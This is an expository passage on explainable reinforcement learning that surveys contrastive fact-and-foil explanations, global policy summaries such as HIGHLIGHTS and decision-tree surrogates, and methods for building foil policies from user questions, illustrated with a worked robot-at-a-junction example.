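# Contrastive explanations and global summaries of sequential decision policies

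## Policies, expected outcomes and the alternative in a why-question

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program that recommends treatments, learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it comes to favour the actions that bring more reward in the long run. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the agent's action in every state it may meet. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to make such policies understandable to people. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers in the field.

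The field exists because people can rarely use a policy in its original form, which is often a neural network that nobody can read. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* that even in a small grid world, where an agent walks to a goal past traps and a monster, the agent has only its coordinates and some reward numbers to go on. Few people would accept either as a reason for what the agent does. Researchers have tried two broad remedies. Some explain a policy by contrast, stating how the agent's actions or expected results differ from an alternative. Others give a global summary, which describes the policy without naming an alternative.

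### A robot at a junction

The terms that recur in this literature are easier to follow with an example. A robot at a junction must choose one of two routes to a goal, and it cannot leave the route once it has set off. The short route takes 4 steps but has a 0.1 probability of ending in a trap instead of at the goal. The long route takes 8 steps and always reaches the goal. Each step gives a reward of −0.5, reaching the goal gives 10, and falling into the trap gives −30.

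The *state* is the information the agent uses to choose an action, here the robot's position. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, which depends partly on chance, and returns a *reward*, a number that may be negative. Each step has a reward of −0.5, and the trap has a reward of −30. A *policy*, usually written π, assigns an action to each state or, in some systems, a probability to each action in each state.

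The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given moment onwards. Many systems multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1, so that a reward counts for less the further off it is. The robot's rewards are not discounted, which is common in tasks with a natural end. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a car that must climb to a goal and receives an undiscounted reward of −1 at every step until it gets there. The value of a position therefore amounts to an estimate of the time still to go.

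Since chance plays a part, what matters for a choice is the average return. The *value* of a state is the return that an agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the total reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. For the robot at the junction the two Q-values are:

Short route: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 − 4 × 0.5 = 9 − 3 − 2 = 4

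Long route: 10 − 8 × 0.5 = 10 − 4 = 6

An agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value therefore takes the long route, and the junction has a value of 6 under that policy. If the trap probability were 0.05, the two routes would be worth the same, and below that the robot should take the short one.

A *rollout* is a simulated run of a policy from a given state. It requires a model of how the environment responds to actions. If the designer has none, van der Waa and colleagues suggest training one alongside the agent. Rollouts are the usual way to find out what a policy leads to when the sums are too hard to work out by hand, but a single rollout can be badly misleading. A rollout of the short route reaches the goal with a total of 8 nine times in ten, and otherwise ends at −32. The long route always brings 6. A person who watched one run of each route would probably see the short one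 do better and conclude that the robot had chosen wrongly.

The *expected outcome* of an action or a policy is what is likely to follow from it, averaged over chance. People can state it in rewards or in events. "The short route is worth 4" and "one trip in ten ends in the trap" both describe the short route, but only someone who knows the reward scale can interpret the 4.

### One action or the whole policy

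Explanations also differ in how much of the behaviour they cover. A *local* explanation accounts for one action in one state, while a *global* explanation conveys how the agent acts across all its states. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) pooled the papers from three earlier surveys and counted 105 that explain single actions and 192 that explain policies.

The distinction hardly matters for the robot, because it makes only one choice. It would matter a lot in a building with a thousand junctions, where a person could know exactly why the robot turned left at one junction and have no idea what it would do at the others. Some faults also show up only across many decisions. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender that works well except that it plays *The Final Countdown* in answer to one query in ten. The song may be a reasonable choice on any single occasion, and explaining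 that choice would reveal nothing odd, so the operators need an explanation of the pattern.

The most thorough global explanation is the *complete explanation* defined in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022). It is a human-readable function that returns the agent's action π(s) for every state s, without reference to any other policy. The paper uses a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests on the state with an action at the end of each branch. This works well enough when the tree is small, but a policy for a complicated task may need an enormous one. Many global summaries therefore show only a sample of states with the agent's actions, or some stretches of behaviour, and the viewer has to infer the rest.

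### Fact and foil

The case for explaining by contrast comes from philosophy. Lipton (1990), in *Contrastive Explanation*, starts from the view that to explain a phenomenon is to give its causes. But Lipton observes in *Making a Difference* that although the oxygen and the spark both caused the fire, normally only the spark explains it. He suggests that many why-questions implicitly ask "why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened (the *fact*) and Q is an alternative that did not (the *foil*). Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this idea to researchers on explainable AI, along with evidence from psychology that people tend to ask for explanations when something surprises them. On that account, the foil is whatever they had expected.

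Under Lipton's *difference condition*, which Miller quotes, an answer must point to something that helped to cause P and that has no counterpart among the events that led to Q not happening. Lipton illustrates this with an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University rather than to Oxford in 1979. If Monash alone invited him, the invitation explains why he went there rather than to Oxford. If Oxford also invited him, the Monash invitation is still a cause of his going to Monash, but it no longer explains the contrast. His wish to be among good friends does not explain it either, since he had good friends in both places.

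The choice of foil thus determines which causes are relevant. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to build up food reserves explains why the famine struck India rather than other countries. In Miller's example, Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot. This explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action.

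The explanation for the robot's choice also depends on the alternative. If a user asks why it took the long route rather than the short one, the answer is the trap. The reward of 10 for reaching the goal does not explain the choice, because both routes lead towards the goal. If the robot could also have stayed at the junction without penalty, a user might ask why it took the long route rather than stay there. The answer would then be the reward at the goal, and the trap would be irrelevant.

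The two routes also differ in length, and that difference counts against the robot's choice. This kind of complication comes up in nearly every real case. Lipton leaves open what an explanation requires when there are several causal differences and some of them conflict. "Because of the trap" satisfies the difference condition, but a user who proposed the short route presumably did so because it was short, and may want to know that the robot takes four extra steps to avoid a one-in-ten risk.

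A second difficulty arises only with foils that never happened. Lipton's account works most smoothly when there are two actual cases to compare, such as two countries of which only one had a drought. The robot took only one route, so someone has to simulate the other to compare them. For a longer task, the simulation needs a whole *foil policy*, which van der Waa and colleagues build from the user's question.

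### Why a foil should shorten the answer

Miller, following Lipton, argues that answers to contrastive questions should be shorter because explaining a contrast requires knowing only what differs between the two cases, whereas explaining P by itself would require citing all its causes. A foil also shows the explainer which part of the agent's behaviour the questioner has not understood.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, has an example in which one can count the saving. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, and a BDI agent chooses among ready-made plans according to its goals and what it believes. The agent in the example wants coffee and fetches its own staff card in order to use the office kitchen. Asked simply why it fetched its card, it gives six factors:

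- it wanted kitchen coffee
- it had a card of its own
- a staff card was available
- a colleague called Ann, whose office has a coffee machine, was out
- it preferred its own card to a colleague's
- it preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

When asked why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the agent gives two reasons: it had its own card, and it preferred to use that one. Winikoff describes the foil, here fetching a colleague's card, as a filter on the full answer. The contrastive answer omits Ann and the shop because they have no bearing on whose card to use.

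How much a contrastive question shortens an explanation depends on the foil. Lipton holds that a sensible contrastive question needs a fact and a foil with largely similar histories, against which the differences stand out. If the two have little in common, the list of differences may be as long as a full account. People often leave the foil out and just ask "why did you do that?", and Miller concedes that getting a foil from them may be difficult or even infeasible. Defaulting to "why P rather than not-P?" doesn't shorten the answer, because Lipton showed that answering this question amounts to giving all the causes of P. When the foil is unstated, Winikoff considers every valid foil and keeps any factor relevant to at least one of them, which also makes the answer longer.

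Some questioners may also have no foil in mind. Most of the authors Miller reviews believe that every why-question is contrastive, but he also reports Van Bouwel and Weber's view that people ask plain "why P?" questions out of curiosity and contrastive ones when something unexpected happens. Philosophers of science have had a parallel dispute about scientific explanation, which Shan argues in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* is merely linguistic. Whichever view is right, the practical problem for agents seems real. Someone who is seeing a robot for the first time and wants to know roughly what it does has formed no expectation for it to violate. A summary seems more natural to offer that person.

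### Different actions and different outcomes

A contrast between two policies can show how their actions differ or how their outcomes differ, and research papers do not always distinguish the two. The contrastive explanations of Narayanan and colleagues compare actions, giving the agent's action in each state where it differs from that of a known contrast policy and "same as contrast" everywhere else. Van der Waa and colleagues compare outcomes by simulating the agent's policy and the foil policy from the same state and presenting the consequences that only one of them leads to.

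The robot's policy and the foil policy differ in their actions at the junction, where the robot takes the long route and the foil takes the short one. They also differ in their outcomes. The robot takes 8 steps and never ends in the trap, while the foil takes 4 steps and ends in the trap one time in ten. These outcomes give the robot a reward of 6 and the foil a reward of 4.

A contrast of actions cannot replace a contrast of outcomes, or the reverse. Two policies may act differently in hundreds of states and still have the same results, as when one robot always passes obstacles on the left and another on the right. They may also differ in a single state and have very different results, as at the junction. The contrast of actions is enough for someone who works beside the robot and has to predict where it will go. But someone who thinks the robot went the wrong way has already seen the difference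 in action and needs to know how the outcomes differ.

Contrasts of outcome take more computation to produce. Rachum and colleagues define a behaviour by the probabilities of the agent's actions and leave out the consequences, partly to avoid computationally intensive rollouts and the random variation from sampling. An outcome also explains a choice only if the agent expected something like that outcome when it chose. Suppose the robot had come to believe during training that the trap catches one trip in fifty. It would value the short route at 7.2 and take it, while an accurate simulation would value the short route at 4 and the long one at 6. The contrast of outcomes would then show that the robot chose badly, but not why. Miller draws a related distinction between a justification, which gives grounds for thinking a decision good, and an explanation of how the agent reached it.

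### What each form needs from the user

A contrast saves words only if someone supplies a suitable foil and the user knows it. A user who cannot remember what the contrast policy does will learn nothing from the phrase "same as contrast". Narayanan and colleagues point out that even a user who does remember has to make the extra effort of consulting it, so they tested contrastive explanations against complete ones. A global summary needs no foil, but it may be long or leave out the state that the user will care about, and a user who has seen only the summary cannot easily tell what is missing. Experiments are needed to determine which of these drawbacks is worse for people who have to rely on an agent.

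## Global summaries that show one agent on its own

The simplest way to show someone a whole policy is to let them watch the agent, but most of what they would see is dull. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, give the example of a self-driving car that sits in traffic for an hour. They expect viewers to give up or stop paying attention before anything important happens. They propose showing a few short clips instead, like the videos sports scouts compile of a player's best moments, but the clips should also include the agent's failures.

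### Choosing clips by the gap between Q-values

Their algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, treats a state as important if a wrong action there would cost the agent a lot of reward. The score is the Q-value of the best action minus the Q-value of the worst:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The algorithm runs the agent in simulation, computes this score at every state, and keeps a list of the highest-scoring states. Once the list is full, a new state replaces the lowest-scoring one only if its own score is higher. A single frame would mean little to a viewer, so the algorithm saves each state with a clip of what happened just before and after it. In their experiments, Amir and Amir ran 50 simulations and kept 5 clips of 40 states each, 10 of which came after the important state.

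The five highest-scoring states may all show much the same situation, such as a ghost closing in on Pac-Man. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary and replaces that state if the new one scores higher. A less important state can therefore stay in the summary because it looks different from the rest.

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) changed the score when they moved from a game with four actions to one with nine. They subtracted the Q-value of the second-best action from that of the best, instead of subtracting the worst. Some of the nine actions overlap, since "left" and "up-left" often have the same effect, and two of their three agents clearly avoided certain actions. An agent that hardly ever tries an action can't learn a sensible Q-value for it, so the worst Q-value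 in a state may be arbitrary.

The two scores can rank states in opposite orders. Suppose the robot from the earlier example comes to two junctions with three exits each. At junction A the exits are the long route, the short route and a door straight into the trap. At junction B all three exits lead to the goal, in 8, 40 and 44 steps.

| Junction | Q-values of the exits | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
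|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 4, −30.5 | 36.5 | 2 |
| B | 6, −10, −12 | 18 | 16 |

The original score puts A first, only because of a door that no competent robot would use. The later score puts B first, because only one exit there is good. But if two exits at B reached the goal in 8 steps, the later score would fall to 0, however bad the third exit was. Overlapping actions could produce the same effect in Pac-Man. If "left" and "up-left" both escape a ghost and every other action is fatal, the second-best action is about as good as the best, so the summary may omit the state.

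### Two experiments with Pac-Man

Amir and Amir trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Participants watched summaries of two agents side by side, with the score hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents whenever they picked the better agent.

In the first experiment, 40 people saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries, randomly chosen clips and clips from the start of play. The odds of picking the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with the random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the 400-episode agent with the 2,000-episode one. The opening clips were particularly misleading for the pair that differed most, probably because the best agent took risks early and viewers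 mistook this for bad play.

In a second experiment, with 48 people, the odds of choosing correctly were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV beat HIGHLIGHTS only on the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 episodes. People who chose correctly on that pair often mentioned a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker agent.

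In the second experiment, people chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers think a short summary is enough because they do not know what it has left out.

Participants in the earlier study chose between two agents, which is an odd test for a summary of one. Amir and Amir suggest that clips of states where the two agents act differently might serve that purpose better. Huber and colleagues added a task about one agent at a time. They trained three agents on the Atari version of Pac-Man: one for the ordinary game score, one with rewards only for eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. Their 133 participants watched a summary of each agent, described its strategy and picked up to three objects that seemed to matter most to it. They also chose between pairs of agents,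 as in the earlier study.

Some participants saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and others saw random ones. Within each group, about half also saw saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's action. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips did better on both tasks and were more satisfied with what they had seen. The saliency maps brought no significant improvement in most cases, although they helped people identify some aspects of the agents' strategies.

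### Summaries for a particular kind of learner

HIGHLIGHTS has no model of what a viewer will conclude from the clips. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, build such a model into the choice of examples, following earlier work by Huang and colleagues. They treat the summary as a problem in *machine teaching*, which means finding the examples from which a given learner will pick up a given lesson. Here the lesson is the agent's policy π\*, and the learner M is a guess about how people generalise. The task is to choose a set T of k state-action pairs that maximises

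ρ(π̂(T, M), π\*)

where π̂(T, M) is the policy that the learner reconstructs from the examples and ρ measures how similar it is to the real one.

Huang and colleagues assumed that people use *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means they work out which rewards the agent is pursuing and then predict what an agent with those rewards would do. Lage and colleagues also tried modeling people as using *imitation learning*, which means they expect the agent to do whatever it did in similar states, without considering rewards or goals.

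The two learners need different examples. For a learner that infers rewards, every action on show rules some rewards out. One of the test environments is a grid of coloured tiles, each colour with its own reward. If the agent takes action a in state s, then for every other action a′

w · μ(s, a) ≥ w · μ(s, a′)

where w lists the reward for each colour and μ counts how often the agent can expect to meet each colour after that action, with later tiles counting for less. The program looks for the smallest set of runs that leaves only rewards under which the agent's policy is the best one. For an imitation learner, the program adds one state at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces wrong predictions in the states not on show.

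In simulations, a learner usually did much worse with a summary meant for the other kind of learner. With the grid summaries that Lage and colleagues picked for their human study, the reward-inferring learner predicted 91% of unseen actions from its own summary and 20% from the imitation learner's. The imitation learner predicted 63% from its own summary and 24% from the reward-inferring learner's.

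Next, 147 people took the place of the simulated learners. Each saw one summary, either of the agent in the coloured grid or of an agent that uses six blood measurements to choose among four drug treatments (a simulation of HIV with the medical names disguised). They then predicted that agent's action in nine new states.

| Environment | Summary for imitation | Summary for inferring rewards | Random guessing |
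|---|---|---|---|
| Drug treatment | 45% correct | 33% correct | 25% |
| Coloured grid | 38% correct | 37% correct | 20% |

In the drug task, 78% of participants described something like imitation, such as looking for the most similar blood test, and only one described inferring what the treatments were for. The summary based on reward inference was therefore wrong for nearly everyone, and accuracy was 12 points lower with it. This is decent evidence that a mismatch reduces accuracy, but the summaries also differed in format. The reward-inference summary showed short runs of consecutive states, while the other showed twelve separate states and may have covered a wider range of situations.

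There was no such effect in the grid. About 27% of participants described inferring rewards, 15% described imitation, and the rest were too vague to classify. Those who inferred rewards got 66% right, compared with 27% for the imitators, but their accuracy did not depend on which summary they had seen. Nobody assigned participants a way of reasoning, so the more accurate group may just have been more careful. Some participants also relied on features that neither model contained. They thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, even though the instructions said that its choices depended only on colour.

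### Trees that copy a policy

A decision tree gives an action for every state, unlike a set of clips. Saulières counts 17 works that train a tree to copy an existing policy, which makes trees the most common form of *surrogate model*, a readable model that stands in for an unreadable policy. Researchers usually run the agent, record its states and actions, and train the tree to predict the action from the state.

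The reader has to understand the tests in the tree. A branch that depends on the brightness of one pixel would explain nothing, so Sieusahai and Guzdial, whose work Saulières describes, first convert the game screen into a list of characters and objects with their positions. Other researchers let each branch test a weighted sum of several features. Dai and colleagues shrank a policy this way to 1.1% of its original parameters, but even with so few parameters, a person may still be unable to follow the sums.

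Simpler surrogates are easier to read but less accurate, a trade-off that *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) cites as a limit of the approach. A tree could match the robot at 999 junctions out of 1,000 and be wrong at the one with the trap. Someone who read the whole tree would then understand the tree but be misled about the robot. A clip at least shows something that the agent really did. Narayanan and colleagues used trees to test whether people could use a full description of a policy, not whether the description was true.

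### The comparison inside a summary

Lage and colleagues consider it an advantage that their summaries, unlike the method of van der Waa and colleagues, do not require the user to specify a contrast. The user indeed does not have to specify a contrast, but the summary may still involve one.

In the later version of HIGHLIGHTS, a state's score is the Q-value of the action the agent takes minus the Q-value of its second choice. These two actions are the fact and the foil described in the previous section. The algorithm uses the foil to select the state but shows only the fact. A viewer sees Pac-Man turn left and has to work out that turning right would have been fatal. Most people can do that in Pac-Man, but someone watching an agent prescribe drugs probably can't, and the clip wouldn't indicate why the moment was important.

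The scores also depend on the agent's own Q-values, which is a problem when those values are wrong. The robot that believes the trap catches one trip in fifty gives the junction a score of 7.2 − 6 = 1.2, while a robot with accurate beliefs gives it 2. The mistaken robot's summary is therefore less likely to include the junction where it goes wrong. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may fail to recognise the states people would consider important, and suggest pooling the scores of several agents.

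Summaries based on inferred rewards also involve a contrast, since the inequality above compares the agent's action with every other action it could have taken. Imitation summaries and decision trees come closest to having no contrast, because both need only the actions the agent took. But they make assumptions about the user. An imitation summary assumes that people judge similarity the way the model computes it, and a tree is useful only to someone who understands its features. Huber and colleagues preferred HIGHLIGHTS-DIV partly because it makes no assumptions about people's reasoning. This is true of its score, but a user who sees five clips still has to generalise from them.

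### What a summary leaves out

A summary selected by importance doesn't show how often things happen. Five narrow escapes from ghosts might be all the escapes in fifty games or a tiny fraction of them, and Amir and Amir warn that people may give single events too much or too little weight. It also leaves out low-stakes habits. The Q-value gap is probably small each time the music recommender plays *The Final Countdown*, so HIGHLIGHTS would be unlikely to show that fault.

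Other researchers have objected to the kind of moment that the gap selects. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the resulting clips as representative of an agent's best performance and proposes further criteria for choosing what to show. When *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied the original score to Pac-Man, the highest-scoring states were right beside food or close to a ghost. These states show the agent at the point of reward or danger, but not necessarily the positions it was heading for, which a person needs to know to follow its plan.

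The method does not suit some agents. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) points out that the earlier global methods it reviews rely on a discrete set of actions, whereas a robot arm can move by any amount and has no second-best action in the ordinary sense. Video also requires something visible to show, and Amir and Amir doubt that clips would work for a personal assistant, which would need some other way to display its states.

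Written summaries might avoid that last problem. In 2025, Admoni and colleagues compared them with video clips. Their system, SySLLM, turns 50 episodes of an agent's behaviour into captions and uses a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to describe the patterns. The agents moved through small grid worlds, where one task was to find a key and unlock a door. Of 192 participants, 75.5% thought the text was better than HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. But when participants matched a summary to one of three agents on video, the results for the two formats did not differ significantly on any of the three questions.

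The preference for text may be partly misplaced. Several participants liked it because it gave reasons for the agent's actions. But the language model was given only captions of the agent's observations and actions and a running total of its rewards, so any reasons it gave were guesses from behaviour. Six graduate students who checked the summaries against video gave them an average precision of 0.82, with half marks for partly correct points. All six rejected a claim that the agent frequently checked for walls. Newer, stronger language models may make fewer such errors, but they would still have to infer reasons from the same captions.

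## Turning a user's question into an alternative policy

A simulation can show what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, which a summary of what it did can't. But first someone has to turn the user's question into a policy that a computer can run. Van der Waa and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2018. The approach is still unusual. Saulières counts six works that compare an agent's run with an alternative run, and only two of them, including this one, build the alternative from the user's question.

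### From coordinates to concepts

In the grid world, the agent starts at the bottom left and has to reach the top right. Each step carries a small penalty, and a step into the forest carries a slightly larger one. Falling into a trap and ending up next to the monster carry the same large penalty, so a user could not tell from the rewards alone which of the two the agent was avoiding.

The method therefore adds two translations. A function k turns each state into a list of true-or-false descriptions, such as "next to a wall" or "in the forest". A function t takes a description and an action and returns the probabilities of outcomes such as reaching the goal or falling into a trap. The designer marks each outcome as good or bad, which affects only the wording of the explanation. Classifiers, small models that each recognise one concept, can learn these translations while the agent is training.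 The agent still learns from the original states and rewards, so the translations don't change its behaviour.

The designer's choice of concepts limits both what users can ask and what explanations can contain. Users can ask about walls only because one of the classifiers recognises walls. If no classifier recognised dead ends, users could not ask about them and explanations could not include them.

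### A policy for "right until the wall, then up"

In the paper's example, a user asks why the agent moves up and then right, instead of moving right until it hits a wall and then up. The agent's learned policy, π_t, is the fact. The foil is harder to specify because the user has described only part of a policy. The user doesn't say what the agent should do if the monster blocks the way, or where it should go after moving up.

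Van der Waa and colleagues fill these gaps with the agent's own Q-values:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t contains the agent's learned Q-values, and Q_I adds a bonus for the actions the user proposed. The foil policy π_f chooses actions from their sum, Q_f, in the same way the agent chooses from Q_t. In the example, "right" gets a bonus large enough to raise its value above that of the agent's preferred action. Once the classifiers detect a wall on the right, "up" gets the bonus instead. The paper gives this rule for the example but no procedure for deriving such rules from English, so a person would have to write a rule for each question.

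To learn Q_I, the program simulates the next n steps and gives a reward for each foil action:

R_I(s_i, a_f) = (λ_f / λ) · w(s_i, s_t) · [R(s_i, a_f) − R(s_i, a_t)] · (1 + ε)

Here s_t is the state the question is about and s_i is a state reached later in the simulation. The foil's action is a_f and the agent's is a_t. The agent's discount factor is λ, and Q_I has its own, λ_f. The positive number ε controls how strongly the foil policy should prefer the user's action. The weight w is a Gaussian function of the distance d between the two states:

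w(s_i, s_t) = exp(−(d(s_i, s_t) / σ)²)

The weight is 1 at the starting state, 0.37 at a distance of σ, and about 0.0001 at 3σ. The foil policy should therefore follow the user's suggestion at first and gradually return to the agent's usual behaviour. The paper recommends simulating at least 3σ steps, by which point the bonus is almost zero.

The foil's discount factor, λ_f, determines how much later bonuses count in Q_I. When λ_f is 0, only the bonus for the next action counts, and the foil policy is meant to take the user's action at every step near the start. When λ_f is close to 1, the policy may take a different action now if that will let it take more of the user's actions later.

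### Checking the bonus with numbers

As printed, the formula for R_I does not achieve this. The term in square brackets compares immediate rewards, but agents often reject an action because of what happens later. For the robot at the junction, the first step has a reward of −0.5 on either route. The bracket is −0.5 − (−0.5) = 0, so the short route gets no bonus and Q_f is the same as Q_t. The foil policy then takes the long route, so the program compares the robot's policy with itself.

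The formula does even worse when the foil starts with a more expensive step. Suppose that an ordinary step in the grid world costs 0.5 and a step into the forest costs 1. With ε at 0.1 and equal discount factors, the bonuses at the starting state are:

| Agent's step | Foil's step | Bonus for the foil |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (−0.5) | Ordinary (−0.5) | 0 |
| Ordinary (−0.5) | Forest (−1) | −0.55 |
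| Forest (−1) | Ordinary (−0.5) | +0.55 |

A foil that enters the forest gets a penalty, and raising ε makes the penalty larger. The bonus favours the foil only when the foil's immediate reward is higher. Even then, a single bonus of 0.55 won't change the choice if the agent's action is worth 2 more in the long run.

The ratio λ_f / λ is also a problem because when λ_f is 0, the ratio is 0 and the bonus disappears, even though this setting should make the foil policy follow the user most closely.

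The prose around the formula makes the goal clear enough: the user's action should end up with a higher Q_f than the agent's. A bonus based on Q-values would achieve that:

B(s_i, a_f) = w(s_i, s_t) · [Q_t(s_i, a\*) − Q_t(s_i, a_f)] · (1 + ε)

where a\* is the action the agent would take in s_i. The bracket now subtracts the foil from the agent's action, so the bonus is positive whenever the foil has the lower Q-value. With λ_f at 0, Q_I is simply B. For the robot, the bonus is (6 − 4) × 1.1 = 2.2, which raises the short route from 4 to 6.2. That beats the long route's 6, so the foil policy takes the short route as the user asked. If the two actions had equal Q-values, the bonus would be 0 and the foil would need a small extra push.

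Even with this correction, the distance weight can make the foil policy stop following the user too early. The user's action is chosen only where w × (1 + ε) is greater than 1, whatever the gap in Q-values. If σ is 5 tiles and ε is 0.1, the foil policy follows the user for only about 1.5 tiles. Raising ε to 1 extends this to about 4.2 tiles, but the wall may be ten tiles away. In this version, how long the foil lasts depends on ε as well as σ, although the paper suggests that σ sets it. It would probably be safer to keep w at 1 until the foil policy has carried out the whole instruction.

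### When the foil departs from the user's words

Some departures from the user's words are deliberate. Van der Waa and colleagues let the agent deviate from the actions the user described when this would allow more of those actions in the long run, rather than forcing it to follow them exactly. They also wanted the simulation to reflect how this particular agent selects actions.

Suppose a trap lies between the agent and the wall. A policy that followed the question literally would walk into it. With λ_f close to 1, the foil policy might step around the trap, because falling in would end the run and lose all later bonuses. This is the fairer comparison if the user assumed the agent would avoid traps. But if the user hadn't noticed the trap, the explanation would omit what they needed to know, because the foil policy never falls in and so the trap isn't one of its consequences.

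It is hard to say which version is right without knowing what the user meant, and the method has no step for checking with the user. The user should at least see the foil's path, since a list of differences in outcome would not reveal the detour. Saulières lists one other work that builds on the user's question, by Alabdulkarim and Riedl. It starts with the user's action or sequence of actions, then continues with the agent's own policy. This keeps the user's actions intact, but a fixed sequence can't express a condition like "until you hit a wall".

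### Comparing the two paths

The program next simulates both policies from the same state. Because chance can make every run different, van der Waa and colleagues suggest using the most probable path, which the program finds by always moving to the likeliest next state. It then translates each path into concepts and outcomes and compares them in one of two ways:

- The relative complement, Path(π_t) \ Path(π_f), contains what happens only under the agent's policy.
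- The symmetric difference, Path(π_t) △ Path(π_f), contains what happens under either policy but not both.

The relative complement can show the user the drawback of the agent's choice without its benefit. If the agent goes through the forest to avoid the monster, the relative complement contains the forest but not the monster, since only the foil meets the monster. The symmetric difference contains both.

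Neither comparison explains the robot's choice at the junction. The short route reaches the goal nine times in ten, so its most probable path ends at the goal, like the long route's. If the concepts cover only corridors, traps and the goal, the two paths contain the same things and both differences are empty. The explanation then omits the trap, which is the only reason the robot chose the long route. If the program also counted steps, that choice would look like a mistake, because the long route takes four more.

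The trap would appear on the most probable path only if its probability were above 0.5, but the robot prefers the long route once that probability exceeds 0.05. Between those two values, the robot takes the long route because of the trap, and the explanation omits it. This is a serious weakness, because people will ask about agents that go out of their way to avoid an unlikely disaster.

Even the most probable path may be unlikely. If each step has a 0.9 probability of going as intended, an eight-step path goes entirely as intended only 43% of the time.

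The function t already returns probabilities, so the program could include them in its explanation. This would be better than listing every outcome with a probability above zero, which would make a one-in-a-million accident look as important as the trap. The paper mentions a Markov chain as an alternative to a single path. This is a map of the possible states with the probability of each move between them. A simpler option is to run each policy many times and count the outcomes. Ten runs of the short route would have a 35% chance of never ending in the trap, but fifty would have only about a 0.5% chance. The program could then explain that about one trip in ten ends in the trap on the short route and none do on the long route.

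A smaller benefit of counting is that it would distinguish a policy that crosses one forest tile from one that crosses ten. The two may look the same in a set, which records whether something happened but not how often.

### What the pilot study tested

In an online survey, van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of sample explanations about the grid world. Participants chose the one that better helped them understand the agent's behaviour, then indicated which properties had influenced their choices. Some explanations covered the next action and others the whole policy. Some listed all the consequences, while others gave only the contrast with the second-best action or policy.

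Participants preferred explanations of the policy to explanations of single actions, and they preferred a lot of information to a little. The researchers caution that explanations of single actions may have seemed trivial because the best action was usually obvious in such a simple world.

Participants preferred ample information, whereas contrastive explanation is supposed to help by leaving things out. But they did not have to predict what the agent would do, so the survey can't show whether they learned more from the longer explanations.

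It also provides little evidence about the method for building foils, because no participant asked a question and the foils were the agent's own second choices. Second choices are easy to find because the agent's Q-values already rank its actions, but a user may have expected a different action. Unlike the plans of Winikoff's coffee agent, a learned policy doesn't come with a list of alternatives.

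### Having a language model write the foil

By 2025, language models could do some of the translation that van der Waa and colleagues had left to a person. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains an agent that controls the water levels in a four-tank system by adjusting the voltage of two pumps. The user types a question, and a language model, GPT-4.1 by default, selects a suitable explanation tool.

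Users can describe an alternative in several ways. They can name an action, such as setting a pump to 2.5 volts for a certain period. They can also ask for a different manner, such as "more conservative", which the system turns into a number α and uses to adjust the agent's actions:

a′_t = a′_(t−1) + α · (a_t − a′_(t−1))

Here a_t is the agent's own action at time t and a′_t is the adjusted one. If the agent raises the voltage from 2 to 4 in one step and α is 0.3, the conservative version raises it to 2.6, then 3.02, and keeps approaching 4. Values of α above 1 make the behaviour more aggressive.

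When the user asks about a completely different strategy, such as a controller that only switches between two settings, a language model writes the policy as computer code. A second model checks whether the code matches the request, and a third suggests repairs when something goes wrong. In the examples, the alternative policy runs for a fixed period, and then the agent's policy resumes. A fixed period is easier to interpret than a bonus that fades with distance, because the user knows exactly when the alternative stops.

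On 90 test questions, GPT-4.1 chose the right kind of explanation about 97% of the time. There is less evidence that the system can write whole policies, since that test used only ten requests, each repeated seven times. The repair step reduced failures, but a language model judged whether each policy did what the user wanted, and that model could misinterpret a request in the same way as the model that wrote the code. Kim and colleagues did not test the explanations on users.

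Their tool for expected outcomes also uses the most probable path, as van der Waa and colleagues do. This may do little harm if the tanks respond predictably to the pumps, but in a task where rare events matter, it would again leave out events like the trap.

### Asking for a situation

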